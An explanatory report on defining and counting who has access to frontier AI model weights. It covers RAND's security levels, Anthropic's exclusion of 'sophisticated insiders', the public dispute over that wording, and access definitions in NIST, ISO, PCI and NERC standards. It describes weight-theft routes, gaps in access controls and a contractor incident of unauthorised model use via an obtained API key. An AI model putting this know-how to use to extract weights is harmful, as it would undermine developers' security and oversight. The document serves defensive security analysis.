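# Counting who has access to frontier AI model weights: what "access" means and how the definition changes the number

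## Model weights, where they are kept, and who works near them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to input. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, has so many weights that the file holding them takes up terabytes. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without the developer's involvement, so developers restrict which of their staff can access the file.

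The number of people with access to a model's weights depends on what counts as access. An engineer may have permission to open the storage folder that holds the weights. A colleague may lack that permission but run programs on a machine where the model is loaded, and the technician who repairs the machine may work for a different company. A count of folder permissions leaves out the colleague and the technician, while a broader count includes them. A developer could publish either number as "people with access to the weights".

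### What a copy gives its holder

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get a reply. The weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs. The developer can monitor the requests, block some of them, or close the account, but not when someone runs a copy on their own hardware.

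Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with a broad set of classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

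Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a trained model. These prices are old, but they illustrate the gap. Besides computing power, a thief needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. A developer cannot recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

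An outsider who collects enough of a model's answers through an API can train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The new model has different weights and some of the original's abilities, so the outsider does not belong in a count of people who can reach the original's weights.

An incident in April 2026 shows how different using a model is from holding its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first public report that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had intended the model for a small number of companies because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised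 access through a vendor's environment.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in August in its second Risk Report, part of a series of periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. The Next Web does not connect these contractors with the forum group in Bloomberg's story, though the dates and the vendor setting match.

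The contractors count as people who used Mythos Preview without permission, but not as people with access to its weights. Far more people can use a model than have access to its weights. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to a figure The Next Web took from the same report, and rating a model's answers does not require a copy of the model.

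### From training run to serving fleet

A frontier model is trained on thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips, usually graphics processors. No single chip can hold all the weights, so the training software spreads them across many. It also periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which the run can resume after a fault. Early checkpoints are of little use, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model, so a count based only on the final file leaves out people who can read just those checkpoints. The people involved at this stage are the researchers who design and launch the run, the engineers who maintain the training software, and the operators who restart the run after hardware failures.

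Developers then store the finished weights, usually as an encrypted file in a cloud company's storage service. RAND's recommendations for a moderately secure developer include keeping weights on servers and never on employees' own devices, holding the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system, and logging every sensitive interaction. Storage engineers look after the files, platform engineers look after the cloud accounts that hold them, and security engineers manage the keys and decide who can access what.

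Nearly every method of counting access depends on terms used by the people who work near the weights. An *identity* is the record by which a computer system recognises one person or one piece of software. A *permission* lets an identity do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as read the files in one folder. A *role* is a named bundle of permissions for everybody who does the same job. A *credential* is whatever proves an identity at login, such as a password or a physical security key. An *encryption key* is the secret value that turns an encrypted file back into usable weights. *Administrator rights*, called *root rights* on many systems, let their holder override the restrictions on a machine and read or change almost anything on it.

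An *access path* is any chain of permissions, credentials or physical steps that ends in a usable copy of the weights, and one person can have several. An engineer whose role allows reading the storage folder but not using the encryption key can download several terabytes of data but can't decrypt it. An administrator of a machine that already holds the decrypted weights may need neither the folder nor the key. The API key in the April case was also a credential, but it let its holders send requests to models, and Anthropic has disclosed no path from that key to a weight file.

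Before a developer releases a model, researchers usually train it further on narrower data, test it for dangerous abilities, and make smaller or faster versions. Much of this work produces new copies of the weights. Employees also use the model internally, often before anyone outside does. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. The research environment includes people who had no part in the original training run, such as evaluation and safety teams and specialists who study a model's internal workings. Many of them could do their jobs through a restricted interface that lets them use the model without being able to read or copy the weights. RAND points out that most uses do not require free access to the full file.

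To serve the model, deployment software fetches the encrypted file, sends a copy to a machine and decrypts it there. The result is *loaded weights*, a decrypted copy in the memory of the machine and its accelerators. Ordinary accelerators can compute only on decrypted weights, so encryption in storage does not protect this copy. The main technical answer is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data while a chip is working on it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was promising, but in mid-2024 RAND still called it nascent and not ready for production. Release engineers run the deployment software. Inference engineers, who make the model answer quickly and cheaply, work on the program that holds the loaded weights. Site reliability engineers keep the machines running and often have administrator rights to do so.

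A popular model needs a *serving fleet*, many machines that each hold the weights or a share of them, and the fleet can be spread across several cloud companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists the company's models and the services through which customers reach them. Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Versions for national security work ran on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material. Such a list is a good place to begin a count, but whoever is counting still has to establish whose machines hold the weights for each service. Where the machines belong to a company other than the developer, the count may have to include *outside staff*: the cloud company's administrators, the data centre's technicians and guards, and the hardware vendor's repair crews.

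### Why the number of people matters

Anyone who can reach the weights could steal them. An outsider could also take over an employee's laptop or credentials and do whatever the employee could do. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and the AI companies, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

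The chance that at least one person with access tries to steal the weights or is compromised by an attacker grows with the size of the group. Suppose that each person has a one in a thousand chance of this each year, and that these chances are independent. The probability for a group of *n* is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2 per cent for 20 people, 18 per cent for 200 and 86 per cent for 2,000. The one in a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. Independence is also doubtful, since colleagues share software and one flaw can expose them all. And one compromised person does not always mean stolen weights, for example where a second employee has to approve the request. Still, cutting the group from 2,000 to 200 would greatly reduce exposure under almost any plausible rate.

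RAND's 2024 report lists reducing the number of people with authorised access to model weights as one of the critical steps for security level 3 (SL3). The report sorts defences into five levels according to the attackers they should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers. SL5 should stop most of the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, which RAND thought no developer could yet do.

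RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought a cut on that scale unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that restricted interfaces greatly ease the trade-off between security and research, since researchers can keep working with a model after losing the ability to copy it. That seems right, but the benefit depends on whether the interface actually prevents copying. If a developer moves 500 researchers to an interface that doesn't reliably do so, its published number improves more than its security.

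### What developers have published

When RAND wrote its report, the leading developers had begun to publish frameworks that tie a model's safeguards to its capabilities. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic announcing its own. RAND objected that the frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans.

Anthropic became more specific in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect for the first time. The announcement describes more than 100 security controls and focuses on one that takes advantage of the weights' large size by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but over eighteen days at ten megabits per second, which gives a security team time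 to notice. The announcement does not include the number of people who can access the weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report kept the ASL-3 tier but called the company's earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". An appendix on weight security describes ten notable controls. Several concern people and their devices: a second employee must approve requests for weight access, staff log in with hardware security keys, only approved devices can connect to systems containing weights, employee devices run only pre-approved software, and holders of privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour. The others restrict where data can go and which networks can reach it, or monitor for anomalies.

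The appendix gives no headcount, and the controls don't provide enough information to work one out. Requiring a second employee's approval does not set how many employees may ask or approve. Requiring a login every hour shortens the useful life of a stolen session but does not reduce the number of people who can start a session. According to the summary on rud.is, the August 2026 report has the same ten controls, with caveats on six redacted and no indication of which six. The summary mentions no headcount either, though it could have left one out.

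Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not state-backed attackers or "sophisticated insiders". A footnote in Anthropic's February report defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 therefore aims at roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's SL3 but aims lower on insiders, because it leaves out the employees with the most direct route to the weights. Anthropic's appendix does not give the number of people who meet the footnote's definition.

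## Deciding what the count should measure

In November 2025, Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders led to a public argument about how many people it covers. The definition dates from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop corporate espionage teams and employees, among others, but a footnote narrowed the part about employees. Anthropic committed to controlling the "basic" risk from insiders with no access to "systems that process model weights", but not the "sophisticated" risk from those who have such access or can request it.

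The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) lists the change as a minor revision in its policy updates, and the policy's changelog gives the reasoning. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from a theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk, but it had not published that number. Nine days later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before announcing that it had met it. He also pointed out that outsiders did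 not know what fraction of employees could get this kind of access.

### Two thousand people or fifty

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, extended the question to other companies' staff in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Anthropic's models run in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a competent team to extract the weights from machines in its own buildings, and that the team would succeed. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without excluding those at its cloud providers, so he concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy. He did not expect such a theft soon, and guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the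 risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant even a team with an executive's backing could not get the weights out. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 update, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. That answer holds only if a cloud company's employees can be Anthropic "insiders".

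Habryka had met nobody outside Anthropic who read the word that way. He estimated that the footnote covered 2,000 to 3,000 people on so broad a reading, whereas he and the people he had asked took it to mean 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights, and he expected more people to meet the definition inside the company than outside it. Habryka did not see why authorisation mattered, since the policy concerns theft. The footnote refers to systems that process weights, and he took it to cover anyone who could walk up to those machines or log in to them. Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded as it was.

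These figures are commentators' guesses. Habryka showed no calculation for his figure of 2,000 to 3,000, and the figure of 50 to 100 is what some readers had supposed. Habryka later wrote that hundreds of people had the opportunity and motive to get at Anthropic's weights, then added that it might be only tens. Karnofsky gave no number, and his expectation implies only that the total is less than twice the number inside Anthropic. The high guess is 20 to 60 times the low one, even though both concern the same footnote and the same company.

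Most of that gap comes from two meanings of access. *Authorised access* is access the developer has knowingly granted to a named person or role. *Effective access* means having at least one access path that works in practice, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. Karnofsky meant the authorised group and Habryka the effective one. A developer can compile an exact list of authorised people from its own records. To count people with effective access, it has to search for access paths, including some through other companies' machines, and it cannot be sure it has found them all.

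Karnofsky's clarification also changed what Anthropic had promised. If only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 is again supposed to stop a data-centre technician without that access. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details. Others in the discussion disputed whether a cloud company's staff could technically extract the weights.

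The wording was still unsettled three months later. One appendix of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report put out of scope "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". A footnote in the appendix on weight security adds people who can request time-limited access. If "or" in the first passage means "in other words", the report defines the same group in two ways, and only one definition includes people who have to request access. Neither passage makes clear whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. According to rud.is, the August report keeps the exclusion and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

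### Five choices behind one number

Even if Habryka and Karnofsky had agreed to count only effective access, or only authorised access, they would still have had to decide five things before counting anyone: which weights to consider, what a person must be able to do with them, whose staff to include, what period to cover, and whether the person must be able to act alone. The figures in the cases that follow are invented.

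A developer has many sets of weights. Anthropic's inventory from February 2026 includes its main commercial models, older models, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, models that only its own staff use, and small models that detect misuse. At that time Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a count of people who can reach ASL-3 weights omits anyone who can reach only Haiku's. Suppose 30 people can read the stored file of a developer's older model, 20 can read the file of its newest, and 12 of them can read both. The count is 20 for the newest model and 38 for at least one of the two. If the files are encrypted and only 8 of the 20 can use the decryption key, 8 people can obtain a usable copy of the newest model. Product names don't reliably identify separate sets of weights either, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude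 Mythos 5 share theirs.

The count also depends on whether it measures the ability to use a model, read its weights or copy them out. Many people can use a model, as the workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms did. Reading the weights means opening the numbers themselves, and copying them out means getting a complete set onto a machine the developer does not control. Karnofsky relied on this difference when he remarked that a company can authorise people to access something they cannot take away. Suppose 60 researchers study a model's behaviour. All 60 can send it prompts through a restricted interface, 25 can also open the weights on machines inside the developer's network because they study the model's internal workings, and 4 can transfer a file as large as the weights to the outside. The number of people with "access" could be 60, 25 or 4. A limit on outgoing bandwidth might reduce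 the 4 to zero and leave the 25 unchanged, so a count of readers would not reflect one of the controls Anthropic emphasises most.

The November argument started over whose staff to include. Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he thought supported his broad reading. Habryka would have included employees or, at most, contractors. Someone in the thread searched RAND's report on securing weights and found one phrase suggesting that insiders might include people other than employees, but almost every passage on insider threats mentions only employees. Suppose that 18 employees and 7 agency contractors maintain a developer's serving fleet, in a building where 30 technicians work for the data-centre operator. Counting only employees gives 18 people with access, adding the contractors gives 25, and adding the technicians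 gives 55. The deployment software also logs in through 5 *service accounts*, which are identities that programs use to act. Including them gives a total of 60 identities, which is useful for some purposes but is not a number of people. Whoever controls the accounts may also belong in the count, and may already be in it.

The count can depend as much on time as on which staff are included. *Standing access* is always active, while *temporary access* is granted on request for a limited period. For example, at noon one Monday, 6 engineers have standing access to a developer's weights and 3 more are using temporary access. Over the past quarter, 35 people besides the 6 have used temporary access, and 90 besides the 6 are eligible to request it. The count is 9 at that moment, 41 over the quarter, and 96 if it includes everyone who could request access. The two wordings in Anthropic's February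 report would give 6 and 96. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, granted after a written justification, a hardware-key prompt and an employee's approval. Fully carrying out the plan would bring the narrower count close to zero. It would not by itself change the wider count, because people who can request access still meet the footnote's definition.

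Finally, a count has to specify whether a person must be able to *act alone*, completing an access path without anyone else's approval or help. Suppose that 40 engineers can request a decryption key but each request needs a colleague's approval, and that 2 administrators can switch the approval requirement off. Two people can act alone, and 42 can obtain the key if one colleague cooperates. Under Anthropic's footnote, an employee whose every request a colleague can refuse is a sophisticated insider on the same terms as one with unrestricted access. But a count of people who can act alone might include nobody in Habryka's scenario, because the cloud executive probably could not extract the weights personally and perhaps no other member of the team could either.

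Even these few options produce 288 combinations. The asset can be one model or all of them, encrypted or usable, which makes four versions. There are also three abilities, four groups of staff (employees alone, then adding contractors, outside staff and software in turn), three time frames, and the choice between acting alone and having help, so the total is 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288. Some combinations make no sense, since nobody can run a model that is still encrypted, but a developer could honestly mean any of the others by "people with access to the weights".

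### What the number is for

The purpose of the count narrows the options considerably. The settings below seem the most defensible for five common purposes, though several are debatable.

| Purpose | Which weights | Ability | Whose | When | Alone or with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating insider risk | Usable copies of any model worth stealing | Copy out | All people, whoever employs them | Average over a year | Alone, with a separate figure for those who need help |
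| Sizing the target for credential theft | Usable copies, plus files and keys that together give one | Read or copy out | People and service accounts | Now and on request | Both, separately |
| Testing a promise | As the promise specifies | As the promise specifies | As the promise specifies | As the promise specifies | As the promise specifies |
| Tracking one company over time | Its most capable model at each date | Read a usable copy | The same groups every time | The same date each quarter, with standing and requestable access apart | Both, separately |
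| Comparing companies | Each company's most capable model | Read a usable copy | Employees, contractors and outside staff | One date | Both, separately |

For insider risk, the formula 1 − 0.999ⁿ from the discussion of group size determines most of the choices about what to count. It gives the chance of theft only if each of the *n* people could steal the weights without help. The value of *n* must also be the average number of people with access over the year, because someone who had access for a month had only a month's opportunity. If 65 people had access during a year but only 50 at any one time, 50 is the better figure for the risk that a colleague turns dishonest or accepts a bribe. For the risk that a spy takes a job in order to steal, 65 may be better, since each newcomer could be a spy.

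Credential theft calls for a wider count, because the person whose account an attacker takes over need not be disloyal or even know that the account leads to the weights. A permission granted by mistake five years ago adds little insider risk while its holder is unaware of it, but an attacker who controls the account may find it. The same is true of accounts left behind by former employees and of service accounts, which have no individual holder to bribe. The count should therefore measure effective access, since a count of authorised people will usually be too low.

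This purpose is also relevant to Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders. If the excluded group included a large share of the technical staff, a criminal group, which ASL-3 is meant to stop, would have many accounts through which it could reach the weights. Anthropic could still keep its promise about criminals, because hardware keys and approved devices can stop an outsider posing as an employee, even though they don't stop the employee. Anthropic could therefore be well protected against criminals and poorly protected against its own staff, but it would need to know the size of the excluded group to judge either protection.

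A count that checks a promise should apply the promise's own definition as written. Where the wording allows two readings, it makes sense to count under both and see whether the verdict changes. In the November dispute it does. The more people the footnote covers, the easier the ASL-3 promise is to keep, because Anthropic promised no protection against anyone in that group. Counting cloud executives as sophisticated insiders therefore gives Anthropic an answer to Habryka, but it weakens the changelog's original justification for the exclusion, which was that few employees could steal a model and which mentions only employees. Habryka suggested three repairs, any of which would have made it clear to outsiders whom to count. In order of preference, they were an explicit exception for the big cloud companies, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider" in the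 policy.

When tracking one company over time, consistency matters more than completeness. A count that leaves out data-centre technicians can still show a trend in the company's own staff if it leaves them out every time. Taking the definition from the company's own policy is risky because policies change. The latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, from July 2026, and there were four versions between it and version 2.2, from May 2025. Not all of these revisions dealt with insiders, but the May 2025 revision alone would have caused a jump on 14 May in any series that counted the people outside the ASL-3 promise, even if no employee had gained or lost access.

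Companies are also hard to compare because they divide the same work differently. Suppose two developers each let 40 researchers read the weights and each depend on 200 technicians with physical access to the machines, but one owns its data centres and the other rents space. Counting only employees gives 240 for the first and 40 for the second, although their exposure is similar. Including outside staff gives 240 for both. Comparing effective access would be more informative in principle, but it tends to penalise companies that search hard for accidental paths, because they will find more of them than companies that barely look. Authorised access is therefore probably the fairer basis for comparison, even though it is the worse measure of risk. Proportions can also mislead. A company that gives access to 200 of its 5,000 employees is more selective than one that gives it to 200 of 400, but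 each has 200 people through whom it could lose the weights.

### Whether one definition can do all of this

A regulator or a developer might reasonably prefer a single definition, which would be simpler to publish and harder to game. The natural candidate is the broadest, which counts everyone with effective access to a usable copy of any of the company's models. That includes people who would need help or would have to request access, and people who work for other organizations. If a developer could show that this count was small, say 30 people, it would have little need for a narrower one.

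Counting everyone who has access or can request it is a poor measure when a company changes how it grants access. Suppose that in January, 80 employees of a developer have persistent access to usable weights and need nobody's approval. By June, the developer has introduced temporary access. Five of the 80 keep persistent access, while the other 75 and 40 more employees can get temporary access with a second employee's approval. The broad count has risen from 80 to 120. A count of only persistent access, as in one passage of Anthropic's February report, has fallen from 80 to 5, and so has the number of people who can act alone.

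The change almost certainly reduces insider risk, because 75 people who could have stolen the weights unaided now need a colleague's approval. The broad count nevertheless rises by half, while the narrow count falls by 94 per cent but leaves out the 115 accounts from which an attacker could now submit a request, hoping that a colleague approves it carelessly. A press release could accurately give either figure as the number of people with access to the weights.

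A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a list instead of a single number. For each person, the list would record which weights they can reach, what they can do with them, who employs them, whether their access is standing or temporary, and whether somebody else has to approve it. The developer could then filter the list for each purpose. For June, this would give 5 people who can act alone, 115 who need approval and 120 in total. The list works well for authorised access, because the developer created those permissions and has records of them. It works much less well for unintended access, which is listed only if somebody finds it. It would also omit the cloud companies' employees at the centre of Habryka's complaint unless their employers supplied the names.

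## Definitions of privileged access in existing standards

Payment companies, electricity utilities and exporters had to define access to sensitive information long before AI developers did, and developers could borrow their definitions. General information security standards mostly count the people who administer systems, while American power grid and export rules depend on whether someone can get the information in usable form. A researcher who reads the weights every day but administers no systems may therefore be counted under the grid and export rules but not under the general standards.

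Five hypothetical people show where the definitions differ. The *researcher* uses an ordinary account to open decrypted weights on a machine inside the developer's network. The *storage administrator* runs the service that stores the encrypted file and can copy the file or let others copy it, but can't use the decryption key. The *key custodian* can use the key and decides which accounts may use it, but can't read the storage folder. The *on-call engineer* has administrator rights on the machines that run the model and hold its loaded weights. The *cloud technician* works for the company that owns those machines and can open them to replace parts, but has no login and no key.

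### Privilege as administration

A common American reference is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's glossary entry for *privileged user* gives the definition from the current fifth revision. It covers any user who has permission, and is "therefore, trusted", to carry out security-relevant functions that are off limits to ordinary users. Five NIST publications share the definition's wording, apart from a comma or the word "who".

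Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.7*, a copy of guidance for American defence contractors, explains that privileged functions usually "involve the control, monitoring, or administration of the system" and its security measures. The storage administrator, the key custodian and the on-call engineer all fit this description, since each of them controls who can reach the data or can override a machine's restrictions. The researcher probably doesn't, because reading a file, however valuable, is not control, monitoring or administration.

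NIST's other glossary entries are less strict. NIST's *privileged access account holder* gives "special access to software applications" as an example of a security-relevant function. If special access to software makes someone privileged, special access to weights arguably should too, though the entry does not mention data. NIST's *privilege* defines a privilege as a right that gives access to an "otherwise restricted object, state, or resource". A researcher with access to restricted weights can therefore hold a privilege without being a privileged user. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2*, the Australian government's control ISM-1508 limits privileged access to "systems, applications and data repositories". This comes closer to covering weights, but it could still apply only to the people who run the repository.

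Auditors certify companies' information security against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27002 is its accompanying guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) reproduces the current guidance unchanged. None of its 38 formal definitions covers privileged access. Control 8.2 recommends that organisations restrict and manage privileged access rights, and a note to it describes these as rights "provided to an identity, a role or a process" that allow "activities that typical users or processes cannot perform".

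Whether the researcher counts then depends on who a typical user is. If most employees can't read the weights, the researcher can do something typical users cannot, and so has a privileged right. But the rest of control 8.2 suggests otherwise. It gives system administrators as its example of people who need privileged rights, and it recommends using privileged identities only for administrative tasks. Reading sensitive information comes under a separate control, 8.3, on restricting access to information, so an auditor would probably assess the researcher's access under that control.

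ISO's control on source code, 8.4, is perhaps the closest analogy to weights. Under it, organisations may give many employees read access to code while reserving write access for "privileged personnel or designated owners". That makes sense when the main worry is that somebody will insert a malicious change, but weights can be stolen with read access alone. A developer that applied this rule to its weights could count a handful of people as privileged and leave out everyone else who could copy the weights. The control also suggests having developers reach code through tools that control what they do with it, which suits weights better and is close to a restricted interface.

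The PCI SSC, the council behind the payment-card security standard PCI DSS, defines a privileged user as "Any user account with greater than basic access privileges." This is the broadest of the three definitions, and like ISO's it defines privilege relative to normal access at the company. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 400 employees can read the weights, which gives them more than basic access. If the developer then lets all 400 read the weights, that access becomes basic, and the number of privileged users, excluding administrators, falls from 20 to zero. The count is therefore a poor guide to risk, because it can fall when a company removes its restrictions.

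The PCI definition also counts accounts instead of people. Ten administrators who each have one privileged account for the storage service and another for the key system count as 20 privileged users, while ten who share one root account count as one. Following ISO's advice to give each person a separate identity would prevent the undercount, but a developer would still have to match accounts to names before publishing a headcount.

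NIST and ISO define privilege by what somebody has granted, so both definitions, read strictly, exclude a permission left on by mistake. PCI's wording describes the access an account has, so it would cover that permission, though a count would include it only if someone checked for it. With the phrase "and therefore, trusted", NIST also assumes that authorised people are trustworthy, which an estimate of insider risk is supposed to question.

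### Wording that would have helped in November

Some definitions of which systems are covered are more useful than the definitions of privilege themselves. Anthropic's footnote on sophisticated insiders refers to "systems that process model weights" but doesn't specify which systems those are. PCI SSC's definition of the "cardholder data environment" is more specific. It includes the people, processes and machines that store, process or transmit card data, as well as machines that do none of this but have "unrestricted connectivity" to those that do. Applied to weights, this definition would add the administrators of machines that never hold a model but can connect freely to machines that do.

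ISO also has separate words for the two groups that Habryka and Karnofsky both called insiders, and using either word would probably have shortened their argument. The Bureau of Indian Standards, following ISO, defines "personnel" as "persons doing work under the organization's direction", including contractors, volunteers and the board. A "user" is anyone with access to the organisation's information systems, including customers and suppliers. If Anthropic had excluded sophisticated *personnel* in ISO's sense, its promise would have covered theft by a cloud company's staff, but excluding sophisticated *users* would have left out cloud staff who had access to its systems.

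### The ability to obtain and use

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for power companies. Its *CIP-004-7*, in force since 1 January 2024, covers access to information about the grid's control systems that would help an attacker. Under Requirement 6, a person has access only with "both the ability to obtain and use" the information, as quoted in Barber's *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (2026), a set of slides from a regional regulator in Texas. *BCSI Revisions* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, another regional regulator, describes the phrase as clarifying what "access" means.

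When a definition of access requires the ability to both obtain and use information, encryption affects who counts. The storage administrator can obtain the encrypted file but can't decrypt it, and the key custodian has the key but can't obtain the file. Neither has access, though together they could produce a usable copy. The researcher can both obtain and use the weights, as can the on-call engineer, who can reach the loaded weights.

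The NERC test rightly leaves out people who can only send prompts to a model. But read very literally, it could also leave out a researcher who took several terabytes of weights home and had no hardware to run the model, because that researcher could obtain the weights but not use them. For weights, "use" should mean being able to read the decrypted numbers, whether or not the reader can run the model.

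NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2021) records that the drafters considered defining "access" for all their standards but decided against it because the word already had different meanings in different standards. A general definition can be very broad. In NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, since superseded, one meaning of access is the "ability and means to communicate with or otherwise interact with a system". Under that definition, everybody who has ever sent a prompt to a model would have access to the system that runs it.

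The duties in Requirement 6 of NERC's CIP-004-7 standard apply to *provisioned access*, which is "the result of the specific actions taken to provide an individual(s) the means" of access, such as a user account, an access card or an encryption key. The word "provisioned" lowers the count considerably. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2020), which is explanatory and not binding, excludes a person who is handed a page in a meeting or sees a whiteboard. It also excludes a worker with access to a substation where protected information happens to be, because the company let the worker in to do substation work.

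The on-call engineer is much like the substation worker. The developer grants the engineer administrator rights to keep machines running, and those rights also make it possible to reach the weights. If a regulator applied the substation reasoning to serving machines, provisioned access would include the researcher but not the engineer, who may have the easier route to a full copy. The exclusion makes sense for a utility, which would otherwise have to list everyone who might come near a filing cabinet, but it would leave a serious gap in a count of people who can reach model weights.

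Under the 2020 rationale, letting a cloud technician reach a device that stores electronic information never counts as provisioning access to that information. The 2021 comments add the condition that the hardware's protection must prevent the technician from obtaining and using the information. An encrypted drive meets this condition, but it is less clear whether a serving machine with loaded weights does.

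This wording will probably last for some time. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves these standards, accepted eleven revised ones in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-004 among those affected. The final draft of its successor, NERC's *CIP-004-8* (2024), keeps the term "provisioned access". The revisions take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

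### What the utilities actually count

Unlike the privilege definitions, NERC's standard includes a procedure for checking the list of people with access. At least once every 15 calendar months, a utility must verify that everyone with provisioned access has an authorisation record and still needs the access. The evidence suggested in CIP-004-8 includes a list of authorised people, a list of people who have been given access, and a record of how the utility resolved any differences. A developer could do the same for model weights, and anyone on the second list but not the first would have access that nobody approved.

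Penalties also depend on the number of people involved. Under CIP-004-7, giving one person access without authorisation is a lower-severity violation. The severity is moderate for two people, high for three, and severe for four or more. The same scale applies when a utility fails to remove people's access by the end of the next calendar day after they leave.

This scale measures errors in the list, not its length. A utility with 300 people on its list, all properly authorised, complies, while one with 10 people, 4 of them unauthorised, has committed a severe violation. RAND's experts, by contrast, debated the length, and some wanted it cut to the low tens. A developer could pass a NERC-style audit with any number of people on its list.

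Fifteen months between verifications is also a long time at a company whose staff often change teams. The next-day deadline covers people who leave, so someone who changes jobs within the company could keep an unneeded access right until the next verification. Under PCI DSS, companies review user accounts and privileges every six months, according to The Art of Service.

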